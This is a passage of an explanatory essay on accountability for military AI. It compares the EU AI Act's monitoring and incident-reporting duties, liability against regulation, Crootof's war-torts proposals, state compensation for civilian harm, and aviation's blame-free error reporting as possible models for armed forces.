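| UN expert group draft, December 2025 | Review of significant changes, and investigation of possible violations | No |
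| CCW review conference, November 2026 | An agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No rules yet |

The review conference could still lead to binding rules, but it didn't open treaty negotiations, and the consensus rule gives every participating state a veto. Any instrument from this process would probably leave out decision-support software such as Maven or Lavender, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. The texts that do cover such software are voluntary and less demanding.

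### How the EU treats civilian AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules for companies after they sell or release a high-risk AI system. Military systems are exempt, but the rules are a useful contrast because they settle several questions that humanitarian law leaves open.

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life. The provider needs a written plan for this. If the system no longer complies with the law, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Organisations that use the system must monitor it, tell the provider about serious incidents and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

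Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents to a public authority. They generally have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, or 10 days if someone has died. They must then investigate, but before informing the authority they may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

The Act classes software that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first as high-risk. If it gave a low priority to a man having a heart attack and he died, the provider would have 10 days to report the death once it knew of it and suspected a link to the software. The Act would not require a report if a European army's targeting software mistook a house for a weapons store.

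The Act justifies its military exemption partly on the ground that international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating lethal force. That is a fair reason to keep consumer regulators out of decisions about air strikes, but international law has no counterpart to Article 72. It doesn't clearly require anyone to collect data on how military software performs, and it sets no deadline for reporting a death to an authority outside the armed forces.

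A military could not adopt the EU AI Act's reporting rules unchanged. The Act counts a death as a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly, which in war would include enemy fighters killed in lawful attacks. A military version would need to cover civilian deaths and mistaken targets instead. Publishing incident reports might also show the enemy how to deceive a weapon. An inspector with a security clearance, working outside the chain of command, could receive the reports in secret and publish only the totals.

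The EU's deadlines would also need changing. Providers have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for war, where outside organisations may take years to gather evidence about a strike. The time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the provider becomes aware of it, so the rule does little if nobody finds out that someone has died. Companies can often learn of a death from customers, hospitals or lawsuits. A military has fewer of these sources, so a duty to actively collect information matters more than the exact length of the reporting deadline.

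There is also little evidence yet of how well the EU's rules work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the requirements for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. Still, the Act shows that legislators can write a fairly plain duty to look for faults and assign it to a named company with a deadline. A defence ministry could put the same duty into contracts with its software suppliers without waiting for a treaty.

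## Whether liability after harm encourages care beforehand

The EU's AI Act requires companies to take particular precautions. A government can instead let companies choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm they cause. The prospect of paying after an accident can work as a safeguard beforehand, because it gives companies a reason to prevent the accident.

### Safety rules or liability

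In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) set out four considerations that help decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for all the harm they do, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each approach costs to run. A factory owner usually understands the factory's machines better than an official does, so it can make sense to let the owner choose the precautions and pay for mistakes. Liability does little to deter people who are bankrupt or whom nobody will sue. But it can be cheaper than regulation, because courts get involved only after harm, while inspectors also have to check owners who would never have had an accident.

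*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) uses a mathematical model of accidents to show why neither liability nor regulation is always better. Regulators lack perfect information, and injurers who may not be sued or may be unable to pay have too little reason to take care. Using both is generally better than relying on one.

One reason to favour liability for armed forces is that a military and its suppliers know far more about a secret weapon than an outside inspector does. But nobody knows about a hidden fault in advance, so liability helps with such faults only if it makes the military look harder for them.

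A rich state could compensate 150 bereaved families, but an officer or a small drone company could not. However, if the national treasury pays, the general who rushed the drone into service bears none of the cost. A government could instead take the money from the weapon's own budget.

The biggest problem is that those responsible may escape being sued. Survivors may not know whose missile hit them, let alone whether software chose their house, and militaries themselves overlook many of the deaths they cause. Even survivors with good evidence may find no court that will hear their case. Abraham (2019), in *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs*, notes that most legal systems deny civilians compensation for losses from fighting. Mauri (2024), in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, explains that state immunity also prevents one country's courts from judging another's use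 of sovereign powers.

Safety rules also have some cost advantage over liability, because reconstructing what happened in a bombed street years earlier is expensive, whereas one set of tests covers every copy of a drone's software. Safety rules are more important for armies than for factory owners, mainly because armies so rarely have to answer to the people they harm.

### A one-in-ten chance of paying

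Suppose an attack has probability *p* of causing a mistaken harm valued at *h*. The expected harm is *p* × *h*, so a precaution that removes the risk is worth taking if it costs less than that. An injurer who cares only about liability, and has a probability *q* of being held liable for the harm, will spend no more than *q* × *p* × *h* on the precaution.

In a hypothetical case where *p* is 1 in 100 and *h* is $5 million, the expected harm is $50,000. If *q* is 0.1, the injurer will spend at most $5,000 on precautions, and so will refuse a $20,000 surveillance flight that would remove the risk. If the costs of worthwhile precautions were spread evenly between zero and $50,000, the injurer would forgo 90% of them.

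International law doesn't let a court correct this by making the few injurers it catches pay ten times the harm. Abraham explains in *Frameworks for Accountability* that the International Court of Justice can order a state to make good a loss but not to pay punitive damages.

Payments have sometimes been very small. *Form and Substance in the Law of Counterinsurgency Damages* (Witt, 2008) reproduces an American payment voucher from Afghanistan, dated June 2005, that reads "Death of Wife / Qty: 1 / Unit Price: $2,500". An army that cared only about the money, and had a one-in-ten chance of paying that amount, would spend no more than $250 to prevent a death that was otherwise certain.

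Real armies have other reasons to be careful. Most soldiers don't want to kill children, and governments fear losing the support of voters and allies. Commanders may also need local people's help. Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro's essay in *The Changing Rules of War* (2017) treats limiting civilian casualties as part of a winning strategy. That motive is probably stronger for troops who patrol a town every day than for an air force that bombs it from a distance.

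Engineers can also take care without the threat of a lawsuit. *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* (Crootof, 2024) describes a DARPA project on reconnaissance in cities. Ethics advisers asked for a system that was easier to understand and less likely to bias its operator. The designers welcomed this as good engineering and changed the system, although they faced no legal liability. Crootof was a visiting scholar at DARPA. This single project also doesn't show how designers behave when a precaution delays delivery.

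### When nobody is guilty

Because war crimes generally require intent or recklessness, an AI failure may leave nobody to prosecute. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) gives the example of an autonomous weapon that patrols the sea for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that a guilty state of mind is especially hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably. Mistakes can also come from a chain of small human and technical errors, so *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues for holding the whole system of people and machines accountable.

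Courts could punish negligence as well, but Crootof opposes this. She argues that accidents are so common in war that "every commander would be a war criminal", and that prosecutors would seem to choose their cases for political reasons. It would also be hard to justify punishing a careless drone operator but not an equally careless artillery officer.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, would instead adapt command responsibility, under which commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates". This rule might apply to an officer who kept launching Kwik's drones after several platoons had reported mistakes. Applying it to the officer who launched the first one would be unfair, since no reasonable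 check would have revealed the fault.

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, but only if it broke a rule. Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, quotes a 1907 treaty under which a warring party that violates the rules must pay compensation "if the case demands". Additional Protocol I contains a similar duty. Mauri argues that the targeting rules require only feasible and reasonable precautions, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach them. On this basis, a claims commission cleared Ethiopia of responsibility for damage from some of its air attacks on Eritrea, though it called the errors regrettable.

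This defence requires more than an honest mistake. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon called the strike an "honest mistake". It also blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, which a military can work to reduce.

With an AI system, investigators would have to establish whether it had a fault that officials should have known about or made an error that nobody could reasonably have prevented. A state that keeps poor logs will find it easier to claim that nobody could reasonably have prevented the error.

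### Payments without fault

Governments often pay victims voluntarily, without admitting wrongdoing. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007, according to a newspaper report cited by Crootof. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to families of people killed by the USS Vincennes, again without admitting fault. The settlement came to more than $200,000 for each person killed, over 80 times the sum on the Afghan voucher.

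*Responsibility to Pay* (Tracy, 2007) found that American units in the same war lacked adequate guidelines for payments and often treated similar victims differently. Voluntary payments can help a family, but they are a weak incentive for care because the state decides whether to pay and how much. Nobody has to establish the cause of the harm, so the military may pay without learning anything about its software.

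### Crootof's proposal for war torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. In a 2016 article, Crootof proposed a similar category in international law, "war torts", for serious violations of humanitarian law that make a state responsible. States would be strictly liable for their autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

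Strict liability also gives a state a reason to consider how often it uses a weapon. Under a negligence rule, a state that had tested its drones properly would owe nothing, whether it launched 100 attacks or 17,000. The amount it could expect to pay under strict liability would grow with every attack.

If Mauri is right that an honest and reasonable mistake breaks no rule, then an unforeseeable failure isn't a violation, and the state would owe nothing under the 2016 proposal. A later article, also titled *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), proposes making states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts, so it would also cover strikes on targets suggested by software such as Lavender.

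| Harm to civilians | War crime | State responsibility under current law | War torts (2016) | War torts (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack on civilians with an autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated use of a drone after commanders ignore reports of a fault | Possibly, if reckless | Yes, if they could feasibly have reduced the risk | Yes, if the violation is serious | Yes |
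| First failure that nobody could have foreseen | No | Probably not | Disputed | Yes |
| Lawful attack with expected, proportionate civilian deaths | No | No | No | Yes |

Mauri proposes a narrower treaty. States would be liable for careless mistakes under the ordinary rules, and would also pay for failures that were nobody's fault. His model is a 1972 convention under which a state must pay for any damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it took every care. People on the ground have no part in the launch, much as civilians have no part in the decision to use a weapon. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes building on an American scheme from the Second World War era that compensates civilian contractors for death and injury from war hazards. It would extend such compensation to any civilian harmed by a state's military operations.

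### Objections to war torts

Powerful states may refuse to take part in a liability scheme. In 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them. Crootof replies that states might accept a tribunal that could hear only these liability claims. Independent lawyers could bring claims for victims who lacked the money to do so or whose governments preferred not to.

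She also thinks that states object less to paying than to being called criminals. Within days, the United States offered to compensate the families of the Vincennes victims, while rejecting accusations of a massacre. If states create no civil remedy, she warns, public anger after a disaster will push courts to stretch criminal law.

States have not yet agreed, though this is a reasonable account of why they might. Governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force. Even the space convention has hardly been tested. After a Soviet satellite came down in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed and did not expressly accept liability.

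Liability could also encourage a military to hide its mistakes. In the invented case above, reporting a mistaken death costs $5 million, while hiding it costs $500,000 on average, because outsiders discover only one in ten hidden deaths. To make reporting cheaper than hiding, a tribunal would have to charge more than $50 million for each hidden death it learned of, or more than $10 million if outsiders discovered half of them. Crootof's independent lawyers would help to expose hidden cases. Under strict liability, victims would not need the military's internal files to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove who carried out the strike.

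Some critics dislike paying compensation for lawful attacks. Abraham would limit compensation to breaches of the law of war, objecting that war torts blur the line between permissible harm and wrongdoing. A government might also treat the payment as a fee for attacking. At $2,500 per death, ten expected deaths would add $25,000 to the cost of an attack, far less than the price of many guided missiles.

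Crootof argues that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, so paying would not excuse an unlawful attack. She finds it troubling that civilians now bear the losses when an attacker decides that some of their deaths are proportionate. That is a strong argument for compensation, but whether compensation makes armies more careful depends on the amount.

The 2016 version could even lead armies to choose more dangerous weapons. Suppose drones mistakenly kill one civilian per 100 strikes, and artillery kills three. If a state always pays for the drones' mistakes but pays for artillery's only when someone was negligent, artillery may look cheaper. The 2022 version removes this distortion because it applies to every weapon.

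### Reporting errors without blame

Aviation encourages people to report mistakes by promising not to punish them for most honest ones. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

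The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

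A targeting officer who approved a strike on a tractor, mistaking it for a tank, and noticed the error just before the strike could file a similar report. Other units would then hear about the error before it caused harm. But an officer who expected a reprimand would be safest saying nothing.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots share the danger with their passengers and usually notice a near miss, whereas a targeting officer may be far from the strike and never learn that it hit the wrong house. Militaries would have to keep many reports secret from the enemy. They also can't promise immunity for every civilian death, because they must investigate suspected war crimes. Even aviation doesn't rely on voluntary reports after a crash. Responsible Statecraft calls for independent investigations of AI incidents, modeled on international aviation rules, with binding access to the evidence.

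A military could protect people who report honest errors and punish those who hide them, while the state compensates the victims. The difficulty is deciding whose budget should pay. Charging the unit or the weapons programme gives its leaders a reason to prevent accidents, but also to discourage reports. Paying from a central fund removes most of the pressure to stay silent but also much of the financial incentive for care, so the military would have to rely more on testing rules and inspections.
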